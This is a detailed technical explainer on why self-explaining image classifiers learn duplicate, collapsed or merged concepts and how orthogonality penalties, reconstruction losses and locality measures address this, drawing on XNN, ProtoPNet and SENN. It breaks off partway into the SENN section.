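# Duplicate and single-signal concepts in self-explaining networks, and the orthogonality penalties used against them

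## How a network explains itself through concepts, and how the concepts degenerate

A self-explaining neural network is a classifier that computes its answer from a handful of intermediate quantities, each meant to stand for a concept a person can recognise. Someone who gets the label "western grebe" from such a network can also see that the label is based on a long white neck, a red eye and a yellow bill. In the designs researchers have tried since 2017, ordinary training has repeatedly made some concepts copies of others, or made all of them carry the same signal, so a list of five reasons may contain only one distinct reason. A common remedy is an orthogonality penalty, an extra term in the training loss that grows as concepts become more alike.

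### From class scores to explanation neurons

An ordinary image classifier is a stack of layers, each made up of units, or neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below and passes it through a fixed function, often the rectifier (ReLU), which turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The layers between the pixels and the output are called hidden layers. The output layer gives one score per class, and the highest score determines the label.

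The weights start out random. Training adjusts them to lower the training loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct labels of a set of example images. Each step computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight (the gradient) and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure, repeats this step on small random batches of images.

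A hidden layer typically has hundreds or thousands of neurons, far too many to serve as reasons. A self-explaining network therefore has a much smaller explanation layer, of perhaps five or ten explanation neurons, and computes the score of a class from these alone, usually as a weighted sum:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here hₖ is the activation of explanation neuron k, wₖ is its output weight, and wₖhₖ is its contribution to the score. To find out what a neuron stands for, a person looks at a heatmap, which marks the pixels or patches that drive it. Prototype networks are a variant in which hₖ is the best match between a learned vector (the prototype) and any patch of the image. The layer is small because people give only a few reasons when they explain something. *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2017) gives the example of calling something a bird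 because it has feathers, wings and a beak.

In joint training, one of two ways to add an explanation layer to a network, the classifier and the explanation layer learn together. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023), in *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, define the joint loss as a weighted prediction error plus an explanation error. They point out that training with this loss is difficult because it requires correct explanations as well as correct labels. Most of the networks relevant here train without correct explanations. For example, SENN, the self-explaining network Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola present in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, learns its concepts along with the rest of the model, using extra loss terms in place of the missing explanations.

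The alternative is to train a classifier first, freeze its weights, and then fit an explanation layer whose weighted sum reproduces the classifier's score as closely as possible. The closeness of that match is the explanation's faithfulness. In a jointly trained network that predicts only through its explanation layer, the match is exact because the weighted sum is the prediction, but passing everything through ten neurons may reduce accuracy. A frozen classifier keeps its accuracy, and any loss in the explanation layer reduces faithfulness instead.

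### One grebe, five neurons

An explanation layer for the western grebe might have five neurons, which would ideally respond to the bird's white neck, red eye, yellow bill, black cap and dark back.

Duplicate concepts are two or more explanation neurons, or prototypes, that respond to the same thing. If three of the five respond to the neck, the user sees five reasons but only three are distinct. ProtoPNet, an early and much-copied prototype network, learns ten prototypes for each class, and *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) lists five of its ten western grebe prototypes as neck parts. The prototypes for the red-breasted merganser also included repeated necks and patches of background. Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, show a ProtoPNet bird class with six of ten prototypes on nearly the same wing pattern.

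In single-signal collapse, the whole layer carries only one useful signal, typically the class score itself. For example, all five neurons can rise and fall with how grebe-like the image is. A layer fitted to a frozen classifier is especially prone to this because its target is one number, and copying that number fits it perfectly. Qi and colleagues built their explanation network around avoiding this solution, which is completely faithful but explains nothing. The collapse can also happen without copies, when one neuron carries the score and the other four carry noise and have output weights of zero.

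A merged concept is the opposite error, in which one explanation neuron responds to two or more things a person would call different, such as the white neck and the rippled water around it. A user who names the neuron "neck" can't explain why it fires on a photograph of an empty lake.

How common duplicates appear to be depends on how one counts them. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) measured the distance between every two prototype vectors of the same class in a ProtoPNet trained on 200 bird species. Each class had ten prototypes, which make 45 pairs, or 9,000 pairs across all classes. Of these, 63 were identical and another 93 lay within a distance of 0.15, the threshold for looking alike. Together these make up under 2% of pairs. But the grebe's five necks among ten prototypes would account for ten of its 45 pairs, or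 22%. The grebe may have unusually many duplicates, and two patches that a person would call the same neck can probably lie far apart as vectors.

### Why training permits copies

Suppose that neurons 1 and 2 carry the same activation h on every image. Together they contribute

w₁h + w₂h = (w₁ + w₂)h

to the score. One neuron with the weight w₁ + w₂ would give the same score on every image, hence the same accuracy and the same classification loss. The duplicate is free. The same goes for a neuron that is a constant multiple of another, or a weighted sum of several others.

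The split between the two weights is also arbitrary, which further hurts the explanation. If the neck should have a total weight of 5, the pairs (5, 0), (3, 2) and (8, −3) all classify equally well, but (8, −3) would present one neck neuron as evidence *against* a grebe.

Lin and Wright attribute duplicate prototypes to training that favours features that separate the classes well. With no term for diversity, several prototypes end up on the same feature. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* suggests that ten prototypes per class may be too many. The two explanations are compatible, because once the prototypes cover a bird's distinctive parts, any surplus ones have to repeat parts already covered.

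Weight decay can further favor duplicates. This routine addition to the loss penalizes the square of every weight to keep weights small. One neuron with output weight w has a penalty of w². If m copies split that weight equally, their total penalty is m·(w/m)² = w²/m. For example, a single weight of 3 has a penalty of 9, while five copies at 0.6 each have a total penalty of 1.8. Ridge regression uses the same penalty and has the same effect. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* notes that each of k identical predictors gets 1/k of the coefficient that one would get alone.

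This calculation omits the incoming weights. Each copy has its own set, and weight decay usually applies to those too. For ReLU neurons, the penalty on the incoming weights then exactly cancels the reduction. A neuron with incoming weights u and output weight w can scale one down and the other up by the same factor without changing its contribution, and the minimum total penalty is 2‖u‖·|w|. If m copies together make the same contribution, their minimum total penalty is the same. Copies therefore lower the penalty when it applies only to the output weights, but otherwise they may only match the penalty of a single neuron.

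A more general result comes from Ziyin (2023), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*. Take any two parts of a network that could swap places without changing its output, as two neurons of one layer can. If their weights differ, then strong enough weight decay makes the total loss lower when both parts take the average of the two sets of weights. Ziyin's smallest example has two weights and the loss

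(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + γ(w₁² + w₂²)

where γ is the strength of the decay. For any γ above zero the minimum has w₁ = w₂ = 1/(2 + γ). In general, "strong enough" is the operative phrase, since data that reward a difference between two neurons can outweigh a weak decay. Still, the effect occurs at ordinary settings. Ziyin trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on small photographs in ten classes, and the neurons of its last hidden layer sorted themselves into blocks with highly correlated activations. Without weight decay such blocks were rare. The last hidden layer feeds a weighted sum, just as an explanation layer does.

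Gradients supply a further reason for copies to persist. Write an explanation neuron as hₖ = φ(uₖ·x), where x is the output of the layer below and φ is the fixed function. The gradient of the loss L is then

- for the incoming weights uₖ: (∂L/∂z)·wₖ·φ′(uₖ·x)·x
- for the output weight wₖ: (∂L/∂z)·hₖ

Two neurons with the same uₖ and the same wₖ get the same gradients, so they are still identical after the update. *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, part of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, checks this on a layer of 16 neurons. With identical starting weights, the largest difference between two neurons' gradients is 0.00; with random weights it is between 0.09 and 0.21, depending on the software.

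Training starts from random weights, so no two neurons are identical at first. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) prove that if two neurons become identical, stochastic gradient descent keeps them identical. They also argue that the noise from random batches can pull training towards such states, even where the loss alone would push it away. In two trained image networks, they found large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights, and higher learning rates typically left fewer independent neurons. They count this as a benefit because networks with fewer independent neurons tend to do better on new images, but it would be a defect in an explanation layer.

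Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, separates twins, but random batches alone do not, according to an older edition of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Tiny numerical noise in the hardware can also separate them, but *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020) found this unreliable. In several runs, the separation was too slow for the network to recover fully within 200 passes through the data.

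### The orthogonality penalty

If copies are free, the obvious move is to charge for them. Let hₖ now stand for the whole list of activations of neuron k over a set of images, treated as a vector. The cosine between two such vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular (orthogonal), and −1 when they are opposite. The basic orthogonality penalty is the mean squared cosine over all pairs of the n neurons:

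P = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σₖ Σₗ≠ₖ cos²(hₖ, hₗ)

Training then minimises the classification loss plus η·P, where the designer picks η. Because of the squaring, a neuron that is the exact negative of another also counts as a copy, which is correct because both carry the same information.

The formula comes from image generation. *Energy-based Generative Adversarial Network* (2016) introduced it as a "pulling-away term" to stop a generator from producing near-identical pictures. The vectors in that paper were the pictures in a batch, and Qi and colleagues later applied the same formula to explanation neurons. The 2016 paper used cosine similarity instead of distance because cosine similarity has a lower bound and ignores scale. Ignoring scale is important for explanation neurons because, under a distance measure, doubling a neuron's activation could separate it from a duplicate without adding any information.

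A four-image example shows how the penalty works. The first two images each show a grebe with one feature hidden, the third shows only a grebe's head, and the fourth shows a bird that isn't a grebe.

| Explanation neuron | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neck | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Eye | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bill | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neck again, twice as strong | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

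For neck, eye and bill, every pair has a dot product of 1 and each vector has length √2, so each cosine is 1/2 and P = 0.25. If the second neck neuron replaces the bill, the two neck neurons have a cosine of 4/(√2·√8) = 1, the other two pairs still have cosines of 1/2, and P = (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.5.

The duplicate doubles the penalty, but the penalty is above zero even for the three distinct concepts. Activations are often non-negative, and two non-negative vectors are orthogonal only if the neurons never fire on the same image. Necks and eyes appear together on most grebes, so the penalty discourages activations that correctly reflect this. Subtracting each neuron's average first removes this part of the penalty. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), a system for text, standardises each concept over a batch in this way and penalises the correlations between concepts. In the table, neck, eye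 and bill then have correlations of zero and P = 0, while the version with two necks has P = 1/3.

Concepts can have zero correlation and still depend on each other. In the table, the bill fires exactly when only one of neck and eye fires, so anyone who knows those two knows the bill. *Gated Concept Adapters* acknowledges that its penalty reduces linear duplication but does not make concepts independent. The formula also doesn't detect merged concepts, because it only compares neurons with each other, and a neuron for neck-and-water may be orthogonal to all the rest. P can also be close to zero in the form of single-signal collapse where one neuron copies the score and the others carry unused noise.

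The slope of cos² is zero where the cosine is exactly 1, so the penalty does not push two perfect copies apart. It starts to separate them once they differ slightly, and for vectors of fixed length the push is strongest at an angle of 45 degrees. The penalty is therefore better at keeping concepts apart from the start than at separating copies that have already formed. Because it is only one of several terms in the loss, training can also leave concepts non-orthogonal if this improves accuracy enough. A hard orthogonality constraint prevents this by constructing the concept vectors to be exactly orthogonal at every step of training.

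### Activations, vectors and heatmaps

The same formula can be applied to different objects, and the choice of object matters more than the formula. When applied to activations over a dataset, as above, it penalizes neurons that fire on the same images.

An orthogonality penalty on weight vectors or prototype vectors can be computed without images. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (2024) applies one to the last layer of its concept extractor, because several concepts relevant to a class tended to capture the same aspect of it. The penalty affects only that layer's weights and encourages concepts to draw on different feature maps, which are the outputs of the layer below.

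Applied to heatmaps, the penalty discourages concepts from highlighting the same place. In an early example from text, the "heatmap" is a set of attention weights over the words of a sentence. *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (2017) puts these weights in a matrix A, one row per map, and penalises ‖AAᵀ − I‖², the squared difference between the maps' dot products and the identity matrix. The off-diagonal part pushes different maps onto different words. The diagonal part pushes each map's squared length towards 1, which a row of non-negative weights summing to 1 can reach only by putting all its weight on a single word. The diagonal part therefore acts as a locality constraint, which is a loss term or mechanism that ties each concept to a small region, or different concepts to different regions.

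Chen, Ling and Zhu (2018), in *Enhancing Sentence Embedding with Generalized Pooling*, set out penalties for all three places in one text model: on the parameter matrices, on the attention maps and on the output vectors. Theirs use distance, and stop charging once two items are far enough apart. That they wrote three separate terms is sensible, because separation in one place does not ensure separation in another:

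- Two neurons can have orthogonal weight vectors, one reading a "black cap" feature and the other a "red eye" feature. If every grebe in the data has both to the same degree, their activations are identical.
- Two neurons with exactly opposite weight vectors have a squared cosine of 1, the worst possible value. With ReLU and no offsets they never fire on the same input, so their activations are orthogonal.
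- Two neurons can respond to the same patch of the head, one to its colour and the other to its shape. Their heatmaps coincide and their concepts differ. Two neurons for the same wing stripe, one on each wing, have disjoint heatmaps and a single concept.

Measures of duplication have the same problem. The count of 156 identical or similar pairs in ProtoPNet came from comparing vectors. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) compares locations in the image instead. Its Distinctiveness Score draws a box of fixed size around the peak of each heatmap and averages the overlap between the boxes of one class. Lin and Wright's Diversity score combines the overlap of prototypes on the same body part with how unevenly the prototypes spread over the parts, and a separate Coverage score measures how well they match annotated parts. On birds, ProtoPNet got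 0.152 for Diversity and 0.443 for Coverage. The prototypes of PixPNet, a variant that ties prototypes more tightly to pixels, were well spread out but often matched no body part, so PixPNet had the best Diversity of the networks compared (0.450) and the worst Coverage (0.250).

Lin and Wright's own network pairs each prototype of a class with its own attention map and penalises responses to the background. It reached 0.427 and 0.596 on the two scores, with an accuracy of 81.69% against ProtoPNet's 76.13%. The network also has an attention layer that ProtoPNet lacks, so the gain in accuracy may not come from diversity. A cleaner comparison is between the network with and without the background penalty. Adding the penalty raised Diversity from 0.277 to 0.427 and changed accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point.

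## The explanation network XNN: several concepts instead of one copied output

Qi and colleagues at Oregon State University gave the clearest early account of single-signal collapse in their work on the explanation network (XNN), which they first described in 2017 and later revised. The classifier is frozen, and only a small second network is trained. This second network has an encoder that computes the explanation neurons, output weights that turn them into a score, and a decoder used only during training.

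The group chose to work without concept labels. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), its retrospective on the project, gives two reasons. People and networks may reach the same decision in different ways, and a network may have learned something for which people have no concept yet. The choice makes duplicates harder to avoid, because no label assigns neuron 1 to the neck and neuron 2 to the eye, and only the training loss can stop both from learning the same concept.

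### Five neurons for one number

In the bird experiments, the frozen classifier was VGG19, a standard image network of the time, fine-tuned on photographs of 200 species. XNN's encoder takes the outputs of the 4,096 neurons in the classifier's first fully connected layer, passes them through layers of 800 and 100 neurons, and ends in five explanation neurons. Each species has its own XNN, which reproduces only that species' score. Five neurons can always encode a single score, though encoding all 200 in them would be difficult.

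Let ŷ be the classifier's score for the western grebe before it is converted to a probability. The easiest solution for XNN is to have one neuron copy ŷ, but the explanation then amounts to "this is a western grebe because it looks like a western grebe".

An orthogonality penalty alone would not prevent this. Take a layer of three neurons and four images, of which the first two show grebes:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
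|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's score ŷ | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 1 (output weight 1) | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 (output weight 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 (output weight 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No two neurons fire on the same image, so the mean squared cosine is zero. Neuron 2 may respond to a branch in image 3 and neuron 3 to a boat in image 4. Both are orthogonal to the score because they are unrelated to it. The penalty is above zero, however, for another form of the collapse, in which all three neurons copy the score and have output weights of 1/3.

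Qi and colleagues give an example of both defects. A plain fully connected network with three explanation neurons learned two with very similar heatmaps, and only one of the three counted in favour of the class.

### Rebuilding part of the frozen layer

Their remedy was to require the explanation neurons to reproduce the score and also hold enough information for a decoder to rebuild part of the frozen layer that feeds them. A network that compresses its input into a narrow layer and then rebuilds it is an autoencoder, and they named their variant the sparse reconstruction autoencoder (SRAE).

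Write z for the weighted sum of the explanation neurons, aⱼ for the activation of neuron j in the frozen layer, and âⱼ for the decoder's estimate of aⱼ. Let Qⱼ be the average of (âⱼ − aⱼ)² over the M training images. With S neurons in the frozen layer, training minimises

1/M · Σᵢ (zᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + β · 1/S · Σⱼ log(1 + q·Qⱼ) + η · P

plus ordinary weight decay on the encoder, the decoder and the output weights. The designer sets β, q and η.

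The first term is the faithfulness loss. Without it, the neurons would summarise the photograph and not the decision.

The second term, the sparse reconstruction loss, discourages the network from only copying the output score. Two photographs can have the same grebe score and differ in everything else, so a decoder that receives only the score can rebuild very little. A duplicate concept gives the decoder no new information, so this loss also discourages duplicates, even without an orthogonality penalty.

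The logarithm keeps irrelevant features out of the five neurons. If the decoder had to rebuild the whole frozen layer, those neurons would fill up with whatever varies most between photographs, such as water and sky. Because the logarithm grows more slowly as an error gets larger, the loss is lower when the decoder rebuilds some frozen neurons well and others poorly than when it spreads the same total error evenly. For example, take two frozen neurons and q = 10. A squared error of 0.5 on each gives a loss of 2·log 6 = 3.58, while a squared error of 0 on one and 1 on the other gives log 11 = 2.40. An ordinary sum of squared errors would be 1 in both cases. Training, rather than the designer, determines which neurons the decoder rebuilds well.

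The third term, here called the pull-away term, is the mean squared cosine P, computed on the explanation neurons' activations over the training images.

The three terms together do not strictly rule out the collapse. One neuron could copy the score while the other four reconstruct whatever is easiest to reconstruct in the frozen layer. This explanation layer would be faithful, could be orthogonal, and would reconstruct the frozen layer fairly well. But if neurons that help the decoder can also add up to the score, a neuron reserved for the score takes up a fifth of the explanation layer for little benefit. How much this waste matters depends on β, the number of explanation neurons, and what the frozen layer contains.

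The published examples suggest that a few neurons contributed most of each score. For a European goldfinch, a neuron for golden feathers contributed 63.1 to the score and one for the red forehead 15.2. For a green-tailed towhee, green feathers contributed 37.2 and the red crown 28.5. The group settled on five neurons because extra ones ended up with output weights of zero, which it took as a sign that the score for one species depends on only a few visual features. That may be right, but a partly collapsed layer would also be expected to have neurons with zero weight.

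### Measuring overlap and spread

The pull-away term compares activations, while the group's test of orthogonality compares heatmaps. To draw a heatmap, Qi and colleagues used ExcitationBP, a method that traces a neuron's activation back through the network to the pixels. They then computed the correlation between the heatmaps of every two explanation neurons over the dataset. For n neurons this gives an n × n matrix R with ones on its diagonal. The two measures are

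O1 = ‖R‖ − √n

O2 = −log det R

where ‖R‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries and det is the determinant. Both are 0 if the heatmaps are uncorrelated, and lower is better. With five neurons, O1 can't exceed 5 − √5 ≈ 2.76, the value for five identical heatmaps. O2 has no upper limit, because the determinant is zero as soon as one heatmap duplicates another or is a weighted sum of several others. With just two neurons, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.99 moves O1 from 0.17 to 0.58 and O2 from 0.29 to 3.9. O2 is thus the more sensitive alarm for a single pair of near-copies.

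The third measure, locality, is an entropy. The bird dataset marks each of 15 body parts with one point per photograph. The group divided the box around the bird into regions according to the nearest marked point and added a sixteenth region for everything outside the box. Pixels closer to the marked point count for more, which keeps large regions like the wing from dominating. If pₖ is the share of a neuron's heatmap that falls on part k, then

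H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

H is 0 if the whole heatmap falls on one part and log 16 ≈ 2.77 if it spreads evenly over all sixteen regions. An even spread over m parts gives log m, so e^H is a rough count of the parts that a neuron covers.

### The bird results

A later version of the paper compares SRAE with three alternatives on all 200 species, with five explanation neurons for each. NN is a plain fully connected network, SAE is a conventional stacked autoencoder, and CAE is another autoencoder. Class agreement is the share of images whose label stays the same when z replaces the classifier's own score. In the table below, the second column of numbers converts O1 into the typical correlation it implies between two heatmaps, and the fourth converts H into e^H.

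| | O1 | Implied correlation | Locality H | Parts covered (e^H) | Class agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAE | 0.66 | 0.41 | 1.97 | 7.2 | about 100% |
| NN | 0.98 | 0.52 | 2.44 | 11.5 | about 100% |
| SAE | 0.88 | 0.49 | 2.20 | 9.0 | about 100% |
| CAE | 0.63 | 0.40 | 2.12 | 8.3 | 69% |

SRAE's heatmaps overlapped less than those of NN and SAE, with no visible loss of faithfulness. They still overlapped a good deal, with a typical correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.52 for NN. CAE has a slightly better O1 than SRAE, but its reproduced scores changed the label on almost a third of the images, so separate heatmaps are evidently easier to get when the neurons don't have to account for the decision.

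Seven parts per neuron is a lot for one concept, and *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that reviewers of the paper objected to it. The group's defence is that six of the 15 parts are on the head, which is so small that a slightly blurred heatmap covers several of them. The frozen layer also limits locality, and SRAE's neurons were about as local as the features the encoder had to work with. In the first version of the paper, the layer's own 4,096 neurons had an average locality of 1.96, and the heatmap of the class score had 2.49.

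More seriously, the retrospective reports that ExcitationBP, which produces the heatmaps, was not always reliable. Later research found that such heatmaps tend to mark strong edges and other conspicuous areas whether or not the classification depends on them. O1, O2 and locality are all computed from these heatmaps, so errors in the heatmaps affect them too. Two neurons that respond to different things could get similar heatmaps because both mark the bird's conspicuous outline.

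Qi and colleagues also tested whether the five heatmaps together cover the evidence the classifier uses. On 30 species, they blacked out every pixel with a response below 5% of the heatmap's peak, filled the gaps with an inpainting algorithm, and ran the classifier on the result. Accuracy fell from 88.0% on the original photographs to 84.3%. With the single heatmap of the class score, it fell to 67.4%. At a stricter threshold of 30% of the peak, accuracy was 41.0% with the five heatmaps and 18.3% with the single one. The five neurons seem to pick up evidence that the single heatmap misses, although five heatmaps probably also leave more of the bird visible.

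### What the pull-away term contributed

None of these comparisons removes only the pull-away term from SRAE, so the difference between SRAE and NN could come from the reconstruction term, the pull-away term or both.

The closest thing to such a test is the first version of the paper, from September 2017, whose loss had no pull-away term. Its experiment covered 30 randomly chosen species. For each, the group trained on 50 photographs of that species and 8,000 of other species, giving the 50 extra weight.

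| | O1, first version (30 species, no pull-away term in SRAE) | O1, later version (200 species, with it) |
|---|---|---|
| SRAE | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| NN | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| SAE | 0.72 | 0.88 |

SRAE's O1 was 31% below NN's without the pull-away term and 33% below with it. Its locality was 1.97 both times. By this comparison, the reconstruction term accounts for nearly all of the difference. Against SAE, the margin grew from 15% to 25%, so the pull-away term may have had some effect. The two experiments used different species, so neither comparison is conclusive.

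The penalty may well have only a small effect on O1, because it acts on activations and O1 measures heatmaps. All five neurons of a species network are supposed to fire on the same species, and the penalty cannot directly move one neuron's heatmap from, for example, the wing to the head.

The 30-species experiment also shows that SRAE was slightly less faithful to the classifier than NN. On test images, SRAE's output differed from the classifier's score by 0.15 on average, compared with 0.12 for NN. These scores usually range from 0 to 50.

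### Scenes and gulls

The group's second dataset was Places, which contains photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Measured locality was worse than on birds. Qi and colleagues attributed this to the object labels, which number in the hundreds and overlap in meaning. A neuron that responds to beds scores poorly because its heatmap falls on "bed", "blanket", "comforter", "cushion", "pillow" and "sheet". The learned neurons looked consistent across images, and the paper describes them with names such as "bed", "PC monitor", "chairs & desk" and "faucet & toilet". A person would probably say that each of the last two names covers two concepts, so these neurons merge concepts by the standard of one neuron per concept, although the paired objects are found in the same rooms.

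To check whether the encoder is necessary, the group skipped it and used the Lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, to pick neurons directly from the frozen layer for ten Places scene categories. Predictions from five neurons missed the classifier's score by 4.34 on average, and predictions from 1,782 neurons still missed it by 1.31. The information behind one score is spread over a large part of the frozen layer, so a short explanation needs new neurons that collect it.

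The group tested whether the explanations help people by asking 30 participants to tell apart four similar-looking species of gull. Participants identified 72% correctly with XNN's heatmaps, 56% without them, and 62% in the study's other comparison condition. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes the rise from 56% to 72% as significant, though it refers to five kinds of gull rather than four.

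The same retrospective reports a failed attempt with four categories of breast cancer cells. Participants did almost as well as the networks after a little practice, and the explanations made no difference. The group concluded that a task has to be hard for people before explanations can improve their answers, and that such tasks are difficult to find. The gull result is good evidence that XNN's heatmaps can teach people something, but weaker evidence about duplicates, since a person could learn to recognise gulls from heatmaps that partly repeat one another.

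### The "A or B" case

The retrospective also describes a failure that turned up in many of the group's experiments. Suppose a class has six images, three with feature A and the other three with feature B, and either feature is enough to identify the class. A person would want one neuron for A and one for B, but a single neuron that fires on "A or B" predicts the class equally well.

The example also includes two images of another class. They have neither feature, but one contains a branch. The target score is 1 for the first six images and 0 for these two.

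| | Output weight | Images 1–3 (A) | Images 4–6 (B) | Image 7 (branch) | Image 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated: neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separated: neuron 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Merged: neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Merged: neuron 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both layers reproduce the score exactly, so the faithfulness loss is zero for both. In each layer, the two neurons never fire on the same image, so their dot product is 0 and the pull-away term is also zero. Therefore, no choice of η can make training favor the separated layer.

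Weight decay on the output weights favours the merged layer, because its penalty is 1² + 0² = 1 rather than 1² + 1² = 2. The incoming weights need not offset this difference. If A and B drive different neurons in the layer below, one detector for both has the same sum of squared incoming weights as two separate detectors.

Only the reconstruction term remains. A decoder can rebuild A and B but not the branch from the separated layer, while it can rebuild the branch from the merged layer but can't distinguish A from B. Which layer has the larger reconstruction error depends on how many frozen neurons each feature drives. Suppose that q = 10, that A and B drive one frozen neuron each, and that the branch drives m. Each of these neurons is 1 when its feature is present and 0 otherwise.

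- With the merged layer, the best estimate for A is 1/2 on each of the first six images. This gives Q = 6 · ¼ / 8 = 0.1875, and the same for B. The two log penalties add up to 2·log 2.875 = 2.11.
- With the separated layer, images 7 and 8 have identical activations, so the best estimate for the branch is 1/2 on both. This gives Q = 2 · ¼ / 8 = 0.0625 for each of the m neurons, and the log penalties add up to m·log 1.625 = 0.49m.

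The separated layer has the lower loss if the branch drives up to four frozen neurons, and the merged layer does if it drives five or more. A background that occupies much of the frozen layer can therefore make training favour a merged concept, even when the loss includes the term that protects against the copied score.

Qi and colleagues give a real example from the XNN for the downy woodpecker. Only males of this species have a red spot on the head. Neuron 1 responded to the red spot on males and to stripes on the head and body on females. Neuron 2 responded to the stripes on the body in both sexes. Because neuron 1 merged two concepts, it partly duplicated neuron 2 on photographs of females, where both responded to stripes. Qi and colleagues note that orthogonality and locality were worse on the females.

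Alternative cues are common in image classifiers. In a separate search over 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the group looked for small regions that were each enough to preserve at least 90% of the classifier's confidence. About 30% of the photographs had more than one such region, counting only regions that shared at most one of the image's 49 patches. Unlike A and B, which are alternatives across images, these regions are alternatives within one image, but in both cases the classifier can do without any particular cue.

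According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, the loss lacks a term for purity, the degree to which a neuron responds to one thing as people understand it. The group saw no good way to compute it. The obvious test, whether the images or activations that excite a neuron lie close together, is unreliable. The frozen network's own neurons often mix several features, so distances between activations need not match what people find similar, and neither need distances between pixels.

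### Five people name the neurons

The group therefore turned to human judgement. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) built XNNs for 12 bird species, with an orthogonality term in the training loss, and had five annotators sort the heatmaps into groups that made sense to them. The annotators saw all heatmaps of one species together, without knowing which neuron each came from. They could name groups freely and leave heatmaps out. The researchers call each group a visual concept.

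The XNNs were faithful to the classifier, matching its accuracy on 11 of the 12 species and slightly exceeding it on the green jay (96.5% against 94.7%).

To spare the annotators meaningless heatmaps, the study kept only the significant neurons for each image, meaning the smallest set that supplied at least 90% of the positive part of the score. The 691 photographs had 1,502 significant neurons in total, or about 2.2 per image out of a possible five. The average ranged from 1.2 for the northern fulmar to 2.9 for the green jay.

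The study then measured in both directions how well the groups matched the neurons:

- From concept to neuron, take each visual concept, find the neuron that supplied most of its heatmaps, and count the share of heatmaps that came from that neuron. The average was between 0.65 and 0.67, depending on the annotator. About a third of the heatmaps thus came from some other neuron, which is what duplicate concepts would produce.
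- From neuron to concept, take each neuron, find the visual concept that annotators most often assigned to it, and count the share of its named heatmaps that belong there. The average was between 0.48 and 0.58. Roughly half of a neuron's named heatmaps showed something other than its main concept, which is what merged concepts would produce.

Merging was therefore the more common problem by this count, which fits the "A or B" argument. The common tern did worst, scoring 0.37 from neuron to concept, while the red-winged blackbird scored 0.77 in both directions. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues are not surprised by the imbalance, because usually only two or three neurons matter for a species and people see more visual concepts than that.

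The first measure is automatically high when one neuron supplies nearly all the significant heatmaps of a species. The northern fulmar, with barely more than one significant neuron per image, got the highest value, 0.90. The second measure depends on how finely annotators divide a bird. A neuron will look less pure if the annotator separates "eye" from "head" than if they use "head" for both. In one pairing, an annotator's "wing" covered the same heatmaps as another's "open wing" and "body".

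Still, the annotators agreed more than one might expect. When the study matched two annotators' groups one to one, 78% of the heatmaps that both had named fell into matching groups. This rose to 91% when one annotator's group could correspond to several of the other's. In most species, each annotator left between 20% and 40% of the significant heatmaps unnamed, and usually either all five named a heatmap or none did. Some of the unnamed heatmaps marked the edge of the photograph or an unclear patch of background. Others were understandable but had too few similar ones to form a group.

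For most annotators, fewer than half of the photographs had a name for every significant neuron. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues attribute this to the score being divided unevenly, with one neuron usually dominating the decision and the others often too weak to show anything recognisable. In an extreme case, the black-capped vireo, one annotator's names gave the single word "eye" as the complete explanation for 88% of the photographs.

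## Concept layers trained with the classifier: SENN, FLINT and VisCoIN

XNN attaches its explanation neurons to a classifier that is already trained. In another line of work, which began with SENN in 2018, the network learns its concepts while it learns to classify, so training can search for features that suit both classification and explanation. As in XNN, the concepts are unlabeled, so each design depends on its loss terms to keep them distinct.

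### SENN: output weights that depend on the image

SENN computes the score of a class as

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

where hᵢ(x) is the activation of concept i on image x and θᵢ(x) is its output weight. In an ordinary explanation layer the output weights are the same for all images. In SENN, a second network computes new ones for each image. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola train three networks together: the concept encoder h, the weight network θ, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the concepts. No weights stay frozen.

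With so much freedom, θ could make the concepts irrelevant. If one concept had an activation of 1 on every image, its weight θ₁(x) could serve as the whole classifier. The stability condition is meant to prevent this. Around every image x₀ there must be a distance δ and a constant L such that, for every image x closer to x₀ than δ,

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L · ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

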